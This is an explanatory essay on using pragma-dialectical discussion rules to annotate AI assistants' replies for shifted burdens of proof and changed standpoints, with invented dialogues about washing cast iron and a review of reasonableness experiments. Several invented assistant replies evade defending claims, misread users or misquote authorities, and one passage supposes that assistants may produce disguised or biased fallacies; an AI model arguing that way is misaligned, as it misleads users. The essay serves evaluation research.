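# Using pragma-dialectical discussion rules to detect shifted standpoints and burdens of proof in AI assistants' replies

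## Critical discussion and its ten rules

Pragma-dialectics is a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam and set out in their joint doctoral thesis of 1982. It describes how two parties who disagree can exchange reasons and criticism to find out whether a claim deserves acceptance, and it gives ten rules that both must follow. The founders had human arguers in mind, but the rules concern what the parties put into words, so they could also serve as a standard for AI assistants' replies.

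Suppose a user asks an assistant how to clean a cast-iron pan, and it replies that one should never wash cast iron with soap. The user asks why, and the assistant answers, "Can you show otherwise?"

Pragma-dialectics calls the fault in this answer shifting the burden of proof, and has a rule against it. The user, who has claimed nothing about soap, asked for a reason and was given a task instead. If the user can't carry it out, and few people have data on soap and iron to hand, the assistant's claim stands although nobody has given a reason for it. A check for factual errors or rudeness would miss this fault, because the answer contains neither.

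### Where the theory comes from

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst began working together in the early 1970s, according to *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices* (van Eemeren, 2017). Their thesis, *Regels voor redelijke discussies* ("Rules for reasonable discussions", 1982), came out of more than ten years of joint work, according to *In Memoriam Rob Grootendorst* (Hansen, 2000). The English translation, *Speech acts in argumentative discussions*, appeared in 1984.

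The name "pragma-dialectics" combines pragmatics, the study of how people use language, and dialectics, the study of critical dialogue. *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998) traces the approach to the critical rationalism of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a claim gains credibility by surviving attempts to refute it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst preferred this idea to proof because, as *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) explains, they thought that any attempt to justify a view once and for all ends in an infinite regress, a circle, or an arbitrary stopping point. They therefore ask only whether a view holds up against criticism in a properly regulated exchange.

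In the late 1970s, van Eemeren and Grootendorst showed their model to lawyers, policy-makers and academics, who asked what they could learn from it about how people argue in a court or a parliament. Van Eemeren admits that he and Grootendorst had "not the faintest idea". Much of the later theory came from trying to answer that question, including its account of strategic manoeuvring, the attempt to win the listener over while remaining reasonable. Applying the rules to chat assistants raises the same question about a practice that did not exist when the two developed their model.

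### Standpoints, doubt and the two roles

A standpoint is a position for or against a proposition, and whoever puts one forward takes on a duty to defend it if challenged. Van Eemeren (2018), in *Argumentation Theory*, counts descriptions, evaluations and recommendations as standpoints, along with positions a speaker only hints at, as in "Do we really want to do without a salary?" A statement is a standpoint if the speaker asks the listener to accept something the listener may well doubt, such as "Never wash cast iron with soap."

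Doubting a standpoint is different from holding the opposite one. A person who asks "Why?" has not said that soap is safe and may have no opinion on it. The theory calls the party who defends a standpoint the protagonist and the party who doubts or attacks it the antagonist. The roles apply to one standpoint at a time, so a speaker can be the protagonist of one standpoint and the antagonist of another in the same conversation.

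In the soap exchange only the assistant has a standpoint, which makes the dispute what pragma-dialecticians call non-mixed. The burden of proof, the duty to defend one's standpoint when asked, then lies with the assistant alone. Had the user written "No, soap is fine", the dispute would be mixed, with two standpoints, two protagonists, and a burden of proof for each. If the assistant then asked "Can you show otherwise?", the user would have to defend the claim that soap is fine, though the assistant would still have to defend its own claim. The type of dispute can't be determined from the question alone, so anyone judging the question needs to establish it first.

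### The four stages

The ideal exchange, in which the parties really do put a standpoint to the test, is a critical discussion. It has four stages.

In the confrontation stage, it becomes clear that one party has a standpoint the other does not accept. Unless both can see this difference of opinion, there is nothing to resolve. The user's "Why?" makes the difference clear.

In the opening stage, the parties work out who will defend what, and which facts and rules they will both take as given. The assistant should accept the role of protagonist here. The two might also agree that seasoning, the thin layer of baked-on oil, protects the pan. If they share no starting points, arguing is pointless, since each will reject any reason the other offers.

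In the argumentation stage, which most people think of as the argument, the protagonist gives reasons and the antagonist criticises them. The protagonist may then need to give further reasons. Here the assistant would say that soap dissolves the seasoning, and the user might ask whether that holds for ordinary washing-up liquid.

In the concluding stage, the parties establish the result. Either the protagonist has defended the standpoint and the antagonist gives up the doubt, or the defence has failed and the protagonist withdraws the standpoint. *Argumentation Theory* distinguishes such a resolution from a settlement, in which a vote, a judge or a coin toss can end a dispute without anyone having tested the standpoint. A user who gets tired and leaves the chat can presumably also end a dispute this way.

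In real conversations, people often skip stages, combine them or take them for granted, and they usually leave the opening stage unspoken. Van Eemeren treats the model as a standard for judging discussions, so a missing stage is not a fault in itself. A problem arises when a party does something that prevents a stage from serving its purpose.

### The ten rules

The English version of the thesis contained seventeen rules, some with several clauses. Van Eemeren's 2018 book has a technical set of fifteen and a simpler "code of conduct" of ten, sometimes nicknamed the Ten Commandments because each is a prohibition. The ten are the ones to use for coding replies. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (Van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) reprints them in their 2018 wording. The table paraphrases that wording, takes the stages from the book's list of violations, and adds invented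 replies from the soap dispute.

| Rule | In plain words | Stage | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Neither party may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one. | Confrontation | "This point is not open to question." |
| 2. Obligation to Defend | A party with a standpoint may not refuse to defend it when asked. | Opening | "Can you show otherwise?" |
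| 3. Standpoint | An attack must concern a standpoint that the other party really put forward. | All | To a user who thinks a drop of soap is fine: "Soaking a pan in detergent every night will ruin it." |
| 4. Relevance | A party may defend a standpoint only with arguments, and only with arguments that bear on it. | Argumentation | "Your grandmother would be heartbroken to see soap on that pan." |
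| 5. Unexpressed Premise | Neither party may invent unstated assumptions for the other or disown its own. | Argumentation | After arguing "Soap removes the oil, so avoid it": "I never implied that losing the oil is bad." |
| 6. Starting Point | Neither party may pass something off as agreed when it isn't, or deny what both have agreed. | Argumentation | "Since we agree that soap eats into iron..." (the user never agreed) |
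| 7. Validity | Reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid. | Argumentation | "If soap touches a pan, it rusts. Yours rusted, so soap touched it." |
| 8. Argument Scheme | Where the reasoning is not spelled out in full, a conclusive defence needs a suitable type of argument, correctly applied. | Argumentation | "One reviewer's pan rusted after a wash, so soap ruins cast iron." |
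| 9. Concluding | After a failed defence the standpoint must go; after a conclusive one the doubt must go. | Concluding | "You haven't proved that soap is safe, so it does harm." |
| 10. Language Use | Neither party may use unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording, or deliberately misread the other. | All | Asked what soap does to the pan: "It can affect things in various ways." |

An argument scheme, in Rule 8, is the kind of link that is supposed to transfer acceptance from the reason to the standpoint. The reason may be a sign of what the standpoint asserts, a comparison with it, or a cause of it, and each kind of link has its own critical questions. Rule 7 applies to fewer arguments than one might expect, because people rarely spell out their reasoning in full, so most everyday arguments fall under Rule 8.

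The rules' numbers and names vary between sources. In the 1996 wording that *The Rabbit In The Hat* reproduces, Rules 7 and 8 are reversed, and older texts call Rule 2 the burden of proof rule. Two annotators using different textbooks could both write "Rule 7" and mean different faults.

### The Obligation to Defend Rule

The opening exchange breaks Rule 2. The rule is needed because a discussion stalls before any testing has begun if the party with the standpoint won't defend it. *The Rabbit In The Hat* explains this in terms of rights. Rule 1 gives everyone the right to put forward any standpoint, but anyone who uses that right has a duty to defend the standpoint, and the other party has a right to that defence.

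Rule 2 requires an assistant to defend a standpoint only when the user asks for a reason, so an assistant that asserts something without giving one has not yet broken any rule. In the technical rules of *Argumentation Theory*, the duty then lasts until the party has either withdrawn the standpoint or defended it successfully, unless the opponent will not agree to any shared premises or discussion rules. An assistant may therefore answer "Why?" with "I can't back that up, and I withdraw it."

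Van Eemeren distinguishes two ways of breaking the rule. In a non-mixed dispute, a party who shifts the burden of proof makes the doubter prove the standpoint wrong. *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, by van Eemeren and Garssen, gives students this example: "War is under all circumstances wrong, you can prove me wrong". In a mixed dispute, a party who shifts the burden skips their own defence and presses the other party for theirs.

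A party evades the burden of proof by acting as if its standpoint needs no defence. The assistant might present its standpoint as self-evident ("Everyone knows soap ruins cast iron") or vouch for it personally ("I can assure you that it does"). It might also phrase the claim so that nothing could count against it ("Nobody who really understands cast iron uses soap"). If an expert does use soap, the assistant can reply that the expert doesn't really understand cast iron. Van Eemeren calls this immunizing a standpoint and gives the example "Real men are leaders".

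Asking for clarification does not break Rule 2. Under the technical rules, either party may ask for it at any stage, and the other must give it. "Do you mean washing-up liquid or lye soap?" is therefore a legitimate reply to "Why?", and a question from the assistant does not by itself show a violation. A poor defence does not break Rule 2 either. An assistant that answers "Because one reviewer's pan rusted" has accepted the burden of proof but defended its standpoint badly, which Rule 8 covers.

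If the user then fails to show otherwise and the assistant concludes that soap must do harm, this second step breaks Rule 9, because it treats the absence of a proof as proof of the opposite. *Argumentation Theory* uses the same traditional name for both steps, the argument from ignorance, but they happen at different stages, and either can occur without the other. A coding scheme that used this name as its label would not distinguish them.

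### The Standpoint Rule

Under Rule 3, in the 2018 wording, a party may not attack a standpoint that the other party has not put forward. The familiar violation is the straw man, and *Argumentation Theory* lists several ways of building one. A party can make up a standpoint for the opponent, for instance by emphatically presenting its own view as the opposite of the opponent's, citing the views of a group to which the opponent belongs, or inventing an opponent. It can also distort a real standpoint by quoting out of context, dropping qualifications or exaggerating. The reply in the table exaggerates, turning a drop of soap into a nightly soak in detergent.

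An assistant can also change its own claim. If a user asks it to defend "never wash cast iron with soap", it might correctly explain that a pan left standing in water will rust. That supports a different standpoint, "don't leave cast iron to soak", which the user never doubted. A user who reads quickly may think the assistant has answered the question.

Rule 3 is meant to forbid a protagonist from defending a standpoint other than the one originally advanced, but its wording covers only attacks. Van Eemeren introduces the rule by saying that a difference of opinion cannot be resolved if either party distorts the standpoint, and he explicitly includes the protagonist who makes this shift. Van Eemeren and Garssen also mention the protagonist, in a parenthesis. The book's list of violations does not resolve the mismatch, since it says that either party can break Rule 3 but then lists only straw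 men.

Other rules cover part of the problem. The explanation about standing water violates Rule 4 because it is irrelevant to the original claim. Rule 10 applies if the assistant keeps the word "wash" but stretches it to include soaking without saying so, and Rule 9 also applies if the assistant keeps maintaining the soap claim as though it had defended it. Still, splitting one recognisable fault across three rules is awkward. A coding scheme would do better to give the protagonist's shifted standpoint its own label, justified by the purpose of Rule 3, and to state that this label extends the rule's text.

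A protagonist may still withdraw a standpoint, and *Argumentation Theory* expressly allows the parties to begin a new discussion about a slightly altered version of the old difference of opinion, provided that they go through all four stages again. An assistant that replies, "I overstated that; what I would defend is that you shouldn't leave the pan to soak", withdraws its old standpoint and proposes a new one. The user can see that the soap claim is gone and can decide whether to doubt the new one. The faulty reply doesn't mark the change, so its defence of the new claim appears to support the old one.

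### Why a violation counts as a fallacy

The word "fallacy" usually means something narrower than a broken discussion rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives two common conceptions, a false but popular belief and a deceptively bad argument. "Can you show otherwise?" fits neither, because it is a question, with no premises or conclusion to check for invalid reasoning.

In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is any move by either party, at any stage, that hinders them from resolving their difference on the merits. The ten rules set out what such a resolution requires, so breaking any of them is a fallacy. Logical validity is only one of these requirements. The theory also covers obstacles that had no traditional name, such as immunizing a standpoint or denying an agreed starting point. The label "fallacy" is less damning than it sounds, because a discussion can recover from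 one. For example, the assistant that asked "Can you show otherwise?" may still give its reasons in the next reply.

The definition also splits up some of the old categories. Textbooks treat the faulty appeal to authority as a single fallacy, but Van Eemeren and Garssen show that it can break three different rules. An assistant that says "Take it from me, soap ruins cast iron" offers its word instead of a defence and breaks Rule 2. If it defends the claim only by boasting about itself ("I have absorbed more cookbooks than any chef alive"), it breaks Rule 4, because the boast is not an argument about soap. If it cites a distinguished economist on the care of pans, it breaks Rule 8, because it has used a recognised type of argument but applied it wrongly. Rule 8 also covers attributing to an authority something they never said. Van Eemeren and Garssen consider such misquotation fallacious in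 every context, which matters for systems that sometimes make up citations.

The three faults call for different remedies. In the Rule 2 case the user is still waiting for a defence, while in the Rule 8 case the user has one and can ask whether the economist knows anything about iron. The Rule 2 and Rule 4 versions seem hard to tell apart, though. "Trust me, I have read everything on this" could be a refusal to argue or a very bad argument, and annotators may well disagree about it.

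### Commitments in place of beliefs

Nobody can say with confidence what an assistant believes, or whether it believes anything. This would be a serious obstacle for many ways of judging an arguer, since terms like "evasive" and "insincere" seem to refer to the speaker's state of mind.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst decided early on to keep motives out of the analysis, a principle they call externalization. The analyst asks what a party can be held to because of what it has said. These commitments come primarily from the text, and *Argumentation Theory* adds the context, the inferences that the words license, and background knowledge as further sources. Acceptance and doubt are also treated as things a party does in the discussion, so being convinced means openly accepting the standpoint on the strength of the arguments, whatever one feels about it. Van Eemeren also renames a standard notion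 from speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying things. The philosopher John Searle required speakers to be sincere, whereas van Eemeren requires them to take responsibility for what their utterances commit them to, partly because sincerity is so hard to verify. In their teaching chapter, he and Garssen tell students to disregard whether a party is a Democrat or a Republican, or still bitter about a divorce.

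The founders of pragma-dialectics wanted analysts to be accountable for what they ascribe to people. They were not considering machines, but the same principle applies to AI assistants. An assistant that writes "never wash cast iron with soap" has expressed a standpoint. An analyst can check whether the assistant defends, withdraws or replaces that standpoint, and doesn't need to determine what, if anything, the assistant thinks.

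The wording of the rules departs slightly from the principle. The 2018 version of Rule 10 forbids parties from *deliberately* misinterpreting each other, but a transcript doesn't show whether a misinterpretation was deliberate. The 1996 version required each party to interpret the other as carefully and accurately as possible. Van Eemeren's explanation of the 2018 rule also covers accidental misunderstandings, so annotators can drop the word "deliberately" without losing any of the rule's purpose. States of mind also matter in one other place, because *Argumentation Theory* expects people to follow the rules only if they are in a condition to reason, which exempts, for example, the very drunk. It is unclear what the equivalent condition would be for a language model, and it is probably best to assume that it holds when coding replies.

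## How a reasonable move turns into a violation

The violations in the soap dispute are easy to spot because the invented replies contain little else. In real arguments people often miss them, and for years pragma-dialectics had no explanation for this. Logic textbooks used to define a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin objected that "seems" makes the definition subjective, and argumentation theorists largely dropped it. Van Eemeren writes in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse* that they also stopped asking how fallacies work and why they so often go unnoticed. From the late 1990s he and his colleague Peter Houtlosser took up these questions by extending pragma-dialectics with ideas from rhetoric, the study of persuasion.

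### Trying to win within the rules

People who argue generally want to win, and they also want to be reasonable, or at least to seem reasonable. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call the attempt to do both at once strategic manoeuvring. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (2014) compares it to a ship manoeuvring for the best position in a sea battle. Strategic manoeuvring is not wrong in itself. A lawyer does it when she opens with her best evidence, and so does anyone who picks an example the listener will like.

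In *Strategic Maneuvering*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006) distinguish three aspects of a manoeuvre. The arguer chooses from the "topical potential" (the options open at that point in the discussion), adapts the move to the audience, and decides how to present it.

Suppose the user has mentioned that the pan belonged to their grandmother. When they ask why they shouldn't use soap, the assistant replies, "Soap strips the seasoning your grandmother spent forty years building up. Why risk it?" The assistant chose to talk about the seasoning, though it could have talked about rust, taste or the manufacturer's instructions. It mentioned the grandmother to suit this particular user. In its presentation, it used "strips", which is harsher than "thins", and ended with a question that makes caution look like the obvious course.

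All this is quite pushy, but it breaks no rule, because the user asked for a reason and got one that bears on the claim. If the assistant had written only "Your grandmother loved that pan for forty years", the reply would have broken Rule 4, because the appeal to the grandmother would have replaced the argument rather than added to it.

Every move has all three aspects, but one usually stands out, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser name the manoeuvre after it. Examples are manoeuvring by argument from authority, by repetition, and by conciliation, which means adopting the other party's own arguments. These names are neutral, so an annotator can use them to record the kind of move in a reply before deciding whether anything is wrong with it.

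### What there is to gain at each stage

In each stage of a critical discussion, the parties share a purpose, but each wants to achieve it in the way that suits it best. In the confrontation stage, for example, both need to know what they disagree about. *Fallacies As Derailments Of Strategic Maneuvering* (2002) describes the manoeuvring there as a balance between "an accurate and an advantageous interpretation of their dispute". The aims in the table come from van Eemeren's account, and the replies are invented ones from the assistant whose standpoint is that soap ruins cast iron.

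| Stage | What an arguer tries to gain | A reply within the rules | A derailed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | A dispute about the issues the arguer wants to discuss | "Do you doubt this for everyday washing, or only for burnt pans?" | "So you think pans belong in the dishwasher." (Rule 3) |
| Opening | A convenient division of the burden of proof, and helpful concessions | "Can we agree that seasoning protects the pan?" | "You're the one with doubts, so show me a pan that survived soap." (Rule 2) |
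| Argumentation | The most convincing case, or the most effective attack | "The company that made your pan advises against soap." | "A famous violinist advises against soap." (Rule 8) |
| Concluding | An outcome that counts as a win | "You've accepted both my reasons. Do you still have doubts?" | "You've run out of objections, so it is now a proven fact." (Rule 9) |

The replies in the last column are derailments, which in this theory means manoeuvres that break a discussion rule. (Research on online conversations uses the same word for a slide into hostility, but a derailed reply here can be polite.) Van Eemeren explains a derailment as the wish to persuade overriding the commitment to a critical exchange. Nobody can measure how much an arguer wanted each thing, so the test is whether the reply breaks a rule, however much the arguer wanted to win.

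Van Eemeren gives a case from the Canadian House of Commons in 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had refused to send a government plane to Biafra because it would have to refuel in mid-Atlantic. A member named Hees, known for his drinking, said he had bought the plane himself and it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau answered that it wouldn't need to stop if the honourable member came along "and breathed into the tank". The joke was well phrased and suited its audience, but it left Trudeau's claim about refuelling undefended and made it practically impossible for Hees to keep objecting. Van Eemeren classes the joke as a breach of Rule 1.

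### Why people miss violations

Van Eemeren adopts the communication scholar Sally Jackson's idea of a presumption of reasonableness: people assume that whoever argues with them is keeping to the rules in every move, including the fallacious ones. Van Eemeren and Garssen add that merely offering reasons makes an arguer seem to respect reasonableness. An assistant that answers with three tidy bullet points probably benefits from this, whatever the points contain.

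Sound and unsound uses of a move can also look alike, as two invented dialogues in *The Extended Pragma-Dialectical Argumentation Theory Empirically Interpreted* (2010) show. In one, a speaker recommends a contractor for repairing the dikes, and the other replies that nobody will believe this, because the company belongs to the speaker's father-in-law. In the other, a scientist says his integrity is impeccable, and his opponent asks, "Do you really want us to believe you?" and reminds him that he has twice falsified results. Both replies attack the person and open with nearly the same scornful question. The reply about the father-in-law is a fallacy, but the reply to the scientist is not, because he had made his own honesty the subject of the discussion.

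The uses of a move fall on a continuum from clearly sound to clearly fallacious. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* describes this continuum for threats. Parents who threaten a disobedient child with sanctions at the breakfast table are within their rights, while a threat meant to silence an opponent is a fallacy, and there is a grey zone between the two. Van Eemeren and Garssen add that a case in the middle may be easy to interpret and still belong to neither extreme. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about how to label a reply even if they agree on everything it means.

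Ambiguous wording can hide a violation too. Pragma-dialecticians call this hidden fallaciousness, and van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, explain how it works for the argument from consequences. Good results can support a recommendation, but they can't show that a factual claim is true. An arguer can blur this difference with phrases such as "should be regarded as". The assistant might say, "Soap should be regarded as harmful to cast iron", and, when the user asks why, "Because people who start using soap get careless and leave their pans in the sink." This is a decent reason to treat soap as harmful, but it doesn't show that soap is harmful. A listener who presumes that the assistant is being reasonable will choose the reading that makes the argument work. In experiments, people judged threats and arguments from consequences less unreasonable when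 they were disguised, and a Chinese replication, *For your own good* (2026), confirmed the finding for threats.

The disguise can itself break the rules. Van Eemeren and Garssen say that the unclear phrasing violates Rule 10, and that it also violates Rule 3 if the speaker began with a factual standpoint and now seems to defend a recommendation. They add in a footnote that, strictly speaking, Rule 3 is not violated, because the speaker has left open which of the two standpoints is meant. Their conclusion nevertheless lists "changing the initial standpoint" among the fallacies involved. Anyone looking for shifted standpoints will often meet this problem, since it is impossible to show that an assistant has changed its standpoint if it never stated one clearly. While the standpoint remains unclear, it seems safer to label the reply ambiguous than to label it a shift.

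Whether a move is sound depends partly on the activity type, the conventional kind of exchange in which it occurs. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser compare adjudication, mediation and negotiation. In adjudication, a judge ends the dispute under special rules about who must prove what and which kinds of proof count, and the parties try to convince the judge instead of each other. A mediator only helps the parties towards an arrangement and can't impose one. Negotiators start from conflicting interests and usually aim for a compromise. A lawyer may appeal to precedent, but van Eemeren notes that this may not be legitimate in a scientific discussion. Van Eemeren and Garssen observe that asking whether a witness is reliable is acceptable in a criminal trial but would be out of place in an academic debate. Chats between friends have few fixed conventions, so the participants have more to work out themselves.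 Anyone designing a coding scheme for assistant chats has to decide which activity type they belong to before coding begins.

*Fallacies And Context-Dependence* (2006) treats this dependence on context as a challenge for dialectical theories. If the verdict changes with the setting, the rules might seem to settle very little. Van Eemeren answers that the rules stay the same everywhere, and only the criteria for deciding whether someone has followed them vary. Rule 8, for example, always requires a suitable type of argument, correctly applied, but what counts as suitable differs between a court and a laboratory.

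### Soundness conditions

A list of suspicious phrases would therefore make a bad detector, because a phrase like "Can you show otherwise?" breaks Rule 2 in some disputes but not in others. *Fallacies As Derailments Of Strategic Maneuvering* proposes working out soundness conditions, which each type of move must meet to stay within the rules. The analyst first identifies the move in neutral terms, for instance as an appeal to authority, and then checks its conditions. If the move fails one, it is a fallacy, and the failed condition shows what is wrong with it.

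A sound appeal to authority needs a source with the right expertise and an accurate quotation. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, the source's view must also be relevant at the point where the arguer cites it. The 2002 paper adds a condition about what the parties have agreed, which it illustrates with a game of Scrabble. A player defends a doubtful word by saying that it is in the dictionary. If the players agreed to let the dictionary decide, this is a strong move, unless they chose the Concise Oxford and the player is relying on Webster's. If they agreed to allow only words that everyone at the table knows, the move is fallacious. If they agreed on nothing, the player has broken no rule yet, but the others may object, and they must all then decide whether the dictionary counts.

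A coding scheme would need both sets of conditions. According to the paper, an appeal to the agreed authority is sound. Taken literally, this would include a player's appeal to the agreed dictionary for a word it doesn't contain.

The agreement that a sentence depends on may also have been made much earlier in the conversation. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser list four things to consider when analysing a manoeuvre: the results it can achieve, the reasonable routes to those results, the constraints of the activity type, and what the parties are committed to at that moment. An annotator who sees only the assistant's last reply will usually not know those commitments.

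A user writes, "My uncle says even a drop of soap ruins cast iron. I can't judge the chemistry, so I'll go by what professional pan restorers think." The assistant answers, "Most experts reject that." The reply is a little short, but it is sound because the user has invited an appeal to this kind of authority, the restorers know about pans, and most of them do reject the uncle's claim.

Now suppose a second user, with the same uncle, began the chat by asking, "Can we leave expert opinion out of this and look only at tests?" and the assistant agreed. Ten messages later, the user asks what is wrong with the uncle's claim, and the assistant answers, "Most experts reject that." The statement is still true and the experts are still qualified, but the assistant has broken Rule 8 by using a type of argument it had agreed to exclude. It could have argued for changing the agreement instead of ignoring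 it.

Most users won't have agreed to anything either way. If a third user simply asks whether the uncle is right, the same answer doesn't break any rule yet. The user can ask which experts the assistant means or why their opinion should count, and the assistant must then defend its appeal to them.

Few other moves have conditions as detailed as these. For the charge that an opponent is being inconsistent, van Eemeren and Houtlosser mainly list open questions: what counts as an inconsistency, whether deeds count as well as words, and what it means to have said something "on a different occasion". According to the 2002 paper, criteria precise enough to decide whether someone has broken a rule "are still largely to be developed". The theory therefore provides a method and some worked examples, but anyone designing a coding scheme would still have to write much of the checklist.

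### Judging the move without the motive

Much of the writing on hidden fallacies assumes that arguers knowingly disguise unreasonable moves. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* describes people "attempting to hide and mask clearly unreasonable moves", and van Eemeren and Garssen say that arguers know that fallacious moves are unreasonable and that others may detect them. Arguers who want to break a rule without looking unreasonable will therefore "stretch" a legitimate move to cover the violation. This is plausible for people, but an annotator reading an assistant's reply cannot check whether anything in the system was trying to hide a violation.

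The verdict doesn't depend on the assistant's intentions. *The Extended Pragma-Dialectical Argumentation Theory Empirically Interpreted* warns that strategic manoeuvring is a tool for analysing texts, and that one could easily mistake it for a description of what arguers intend. To use it as a psychological account, one must also assume that arguers roughly know which moves break the rules, expect others to share these norms, and think people who break them deserve reproach. An annotator can leave all three assumptions open and still establish that an assistant agreed to exclude expert opinion and then relied on it.

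Dropping intent means losing the account of stretching, which explains why human violations tend to resemble sound moves. Without it, there is no ready-made reason to expect the same of an assistant's violations. A model that has learned from human writing and from people's approval might well produce disguised violations without meaning to, but that is a guess about training, and pragma-dialectics can't supply the evidence for it. The annotator also can't distinguish a blunder from a trick. An assistant that misreads "a drop of soap" as "a nightly soak" gets the same label whether it lost track of the conversation or tends to make objections easier to answer. A clearer question might fix the first problem but not the second, and the label wouldn't justify calling the assistant dishonest in either case.

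Looking at many replies together can recover some of what is lost. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser speak of a full "argumentative strategy" only when an arguer's choices of topic, audience adaptation and presentation consistently converge, and one can look for this in transcripts. Careless misreadings of a user's position should sometimes make it harder to attack. If nearly all of an assistant's misreadings make it easier to attack, carelessness is a poor explanation, and the developer has reason to look for a bias, even if nobody can say that the assistant intended it.

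## The case for and against these rules as a standard

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst drew up the ten rules themselves, so an annotator who faults an assistant for breaking one needs a reason to trust the rules. Pragma-dialecticians say the rules have problem-solving validity, meaning that parties who follow them can resolve a difference of opinion on the merits, and conventional validity, meaning that ordinary arguers accept them.

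Van Eemeren and Garssen defend the rules' problem-solving validity by asking what would go wrong without each one. Without Rule 9, for example, the parties could test a standpoint and then ignore the result. This reasoning doesn't rely on experiments, and according to *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), data can neither confirm nor refute the problem-solving validity of a normative theory. The reasoning doesn't settle whether people who follow the rules resolve more of their disagreements.

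Conventional validity is a claim about people, so researchers can test it. Van Eemeren and Garssen think they should first show that a rule works, since people can accept useless rules. A family may be happy for the eldest to have the last word, but this custom doesn't test anyone's standpoint.

### How people rate clear violations

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested conventional validity in about 50 experiments between 1996 and 2008, in a project called Conceptions of Reasonableness. Participants read short invented dialogues and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral. In one dialogue, a speaker says that a Ford simply drives better, and the other answers, "How would you know? You don't know the first thing about cars." The researchers didn't ask about the rules directly because they expected abstract wording to be too theoretical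 for most people.

The researchers covered 24 types of fallacy and wrote several dialogues for each. They chose topics unlikely to upset anyone and made every violation as clear as they could. For comparison, participants also rated similar-looking replies that broke no rule. The table shows the average ratings for Rule 2 reported by van Eemeren and Garssen.

| What the speaker does when asked for a defence | Violation | Sound counterpart |
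|---|---|---|
| Shifts the burden of proof to someone who has only expressed doubt | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Presents the standpoint as self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Vouches for it with a promise ("I guarantee it") | 3.29 | 5.18 |
| Vouches for it with an instruction ("Take it from me") | 2.77 | 5.14 |
| Immunizes it against criticism | 2.68 | 4.67 |
| Evades the burden in a mixed dispute | 2.72 | 5.68 |
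| Does the same for a standpoint with a presumption in its favour | 3.45 and 3.48 | 5.68 |

Participants found all these violations unreasonable on average, and they rated shifting the burden of proof especially harshly. Of all the fallacies in the project, only physical threats (2.04) and direct threats (1.86) scored lower. This is encouraging for holding an assistant to Rule 2, because participants judged the move harshly even though "Can you show otherwise?" sounds far milder than a threat. Politeness probably doesn't explain the ratings. Garssen (2008) reports in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks* that he and his colleagues ruled it out as the explanation for the ratings of personal attacks, which are much ruder than shifting the burden of proof.

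Participants rated the sound counterpart to shifting the burden only 4.51, though, one of the lowest scores for a sound move in the project. *The Extended Pragma-Dialectical Argumentation Theory Empirically Interpreted* gives an effect size of .36 for the difference between the fallacy and its sound counterpart, against .63 for evasion in a mixed dispute, the largest in the project. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* describes a later experiment in which 128 vocational students rated shifting the burden less harshly, at 3.06. They also differed more over it than over open threats, with a standard deviation of 1.05 against 0.65.

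The last row of the table shows that participants were more lenient towards speakers who didn't defend standpoints with a presumption in their favour, meaning standpoints that people let stand until someone argues against them. An assistant that repeats received wisdom about cast iron might benefit from the same leniency.

Participants did not reject every fallacy. They gave an average rating of 4.45 to the *tu quoque* or "you too" reply, in which someone answers a criticism by accusing the critic of the same fault. For example, a researcher who was told that his statistics should be in percentages replied that the critic's own statistics were no better. The average covers several settings, and participants consistently judged the move unreasonable in scientific discussions. They also failed to distinguish one form of the appeal to consequences, rejecting a claim because what follows from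 it would be unpleasant, from its sound counterpart, rejecting a claim because what follows from it is false (3.92 against 4.39).

The researchers repeated some experiments in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. In all eight replications that tested personal attacks, participants rated the direct insult least reasonable, the accusation of bias next, and "you too" the most reasonable of the three. In another experiment, 56 secondary school pupils rated such attacks and predicted how friends or relatives would rate them. Their own ratings and their predictions followed much the same pattern. A further 59 pupils rated how far each reply violated a norm, and the order was the same. People therefore seem to regard the norm against personal attacks as shared. This is good evidence for Rule 1, but we learn less from it about Rule 2.

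### What the ratings leave open

Conceptions of Reasonableness tested only Rules 1, 2, 8 and 9, not the Standpoint Rule. Separate experiments on straw men fill part of this gap, but the project provides no evidence that people object when a protagonist swaps one claim for another. A coding scheme for the two faults would therefore start with experimental support for the burden of proof but very little for shifted standpoints.

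The ratings are also weak evidence that people can spot a violation. Garssen writes that the study "was not about recognizing fallacies", which is why he and his colleagues used clear cases in simple contexts. Participants knew which reply to judge, so they didn't have to find it in a long answer. They also didn't have to explain what was wrong with it, and someone who gave it a 2 may have objected to its tone. Even with an average of 2.37, a minority of participants may have seen nothing wrong. Annotators have to find and name the violation, and the project provides no success rate for that task.

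Van Eemeren and his colleagues later studied less obvious violations. In the first experiment on threats, 93 secondary school students rated 42 dialogues, six for each of seven types of reply. In one open threat, an employee who wanted a promotion mentioned knowing about the employer's tax returns. In one disguised threat, a stage manager advised an actress to wear a dress she hated, since it would be a nuisance to have to look for another leading actress. The students gave the open threats an average of 2.81 and the disguised ones 4.39, slightly on the reasonable side of neutral. This difference accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings (eta squared = .10). In the second experiment, 128 vocational students read new dialogues and gave average ratings of 2.74 and 3.76, so the gap shrank from about 1.6 points to one.

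These dialogues probably differ in more than disguise. The open and disguised threats appeared in separate stories, not in two versions of the same story. The statistical analysis allows for chance differences between stories, but blackmail over taxes, however politely phrased, seems worse than a warning about losing a part.

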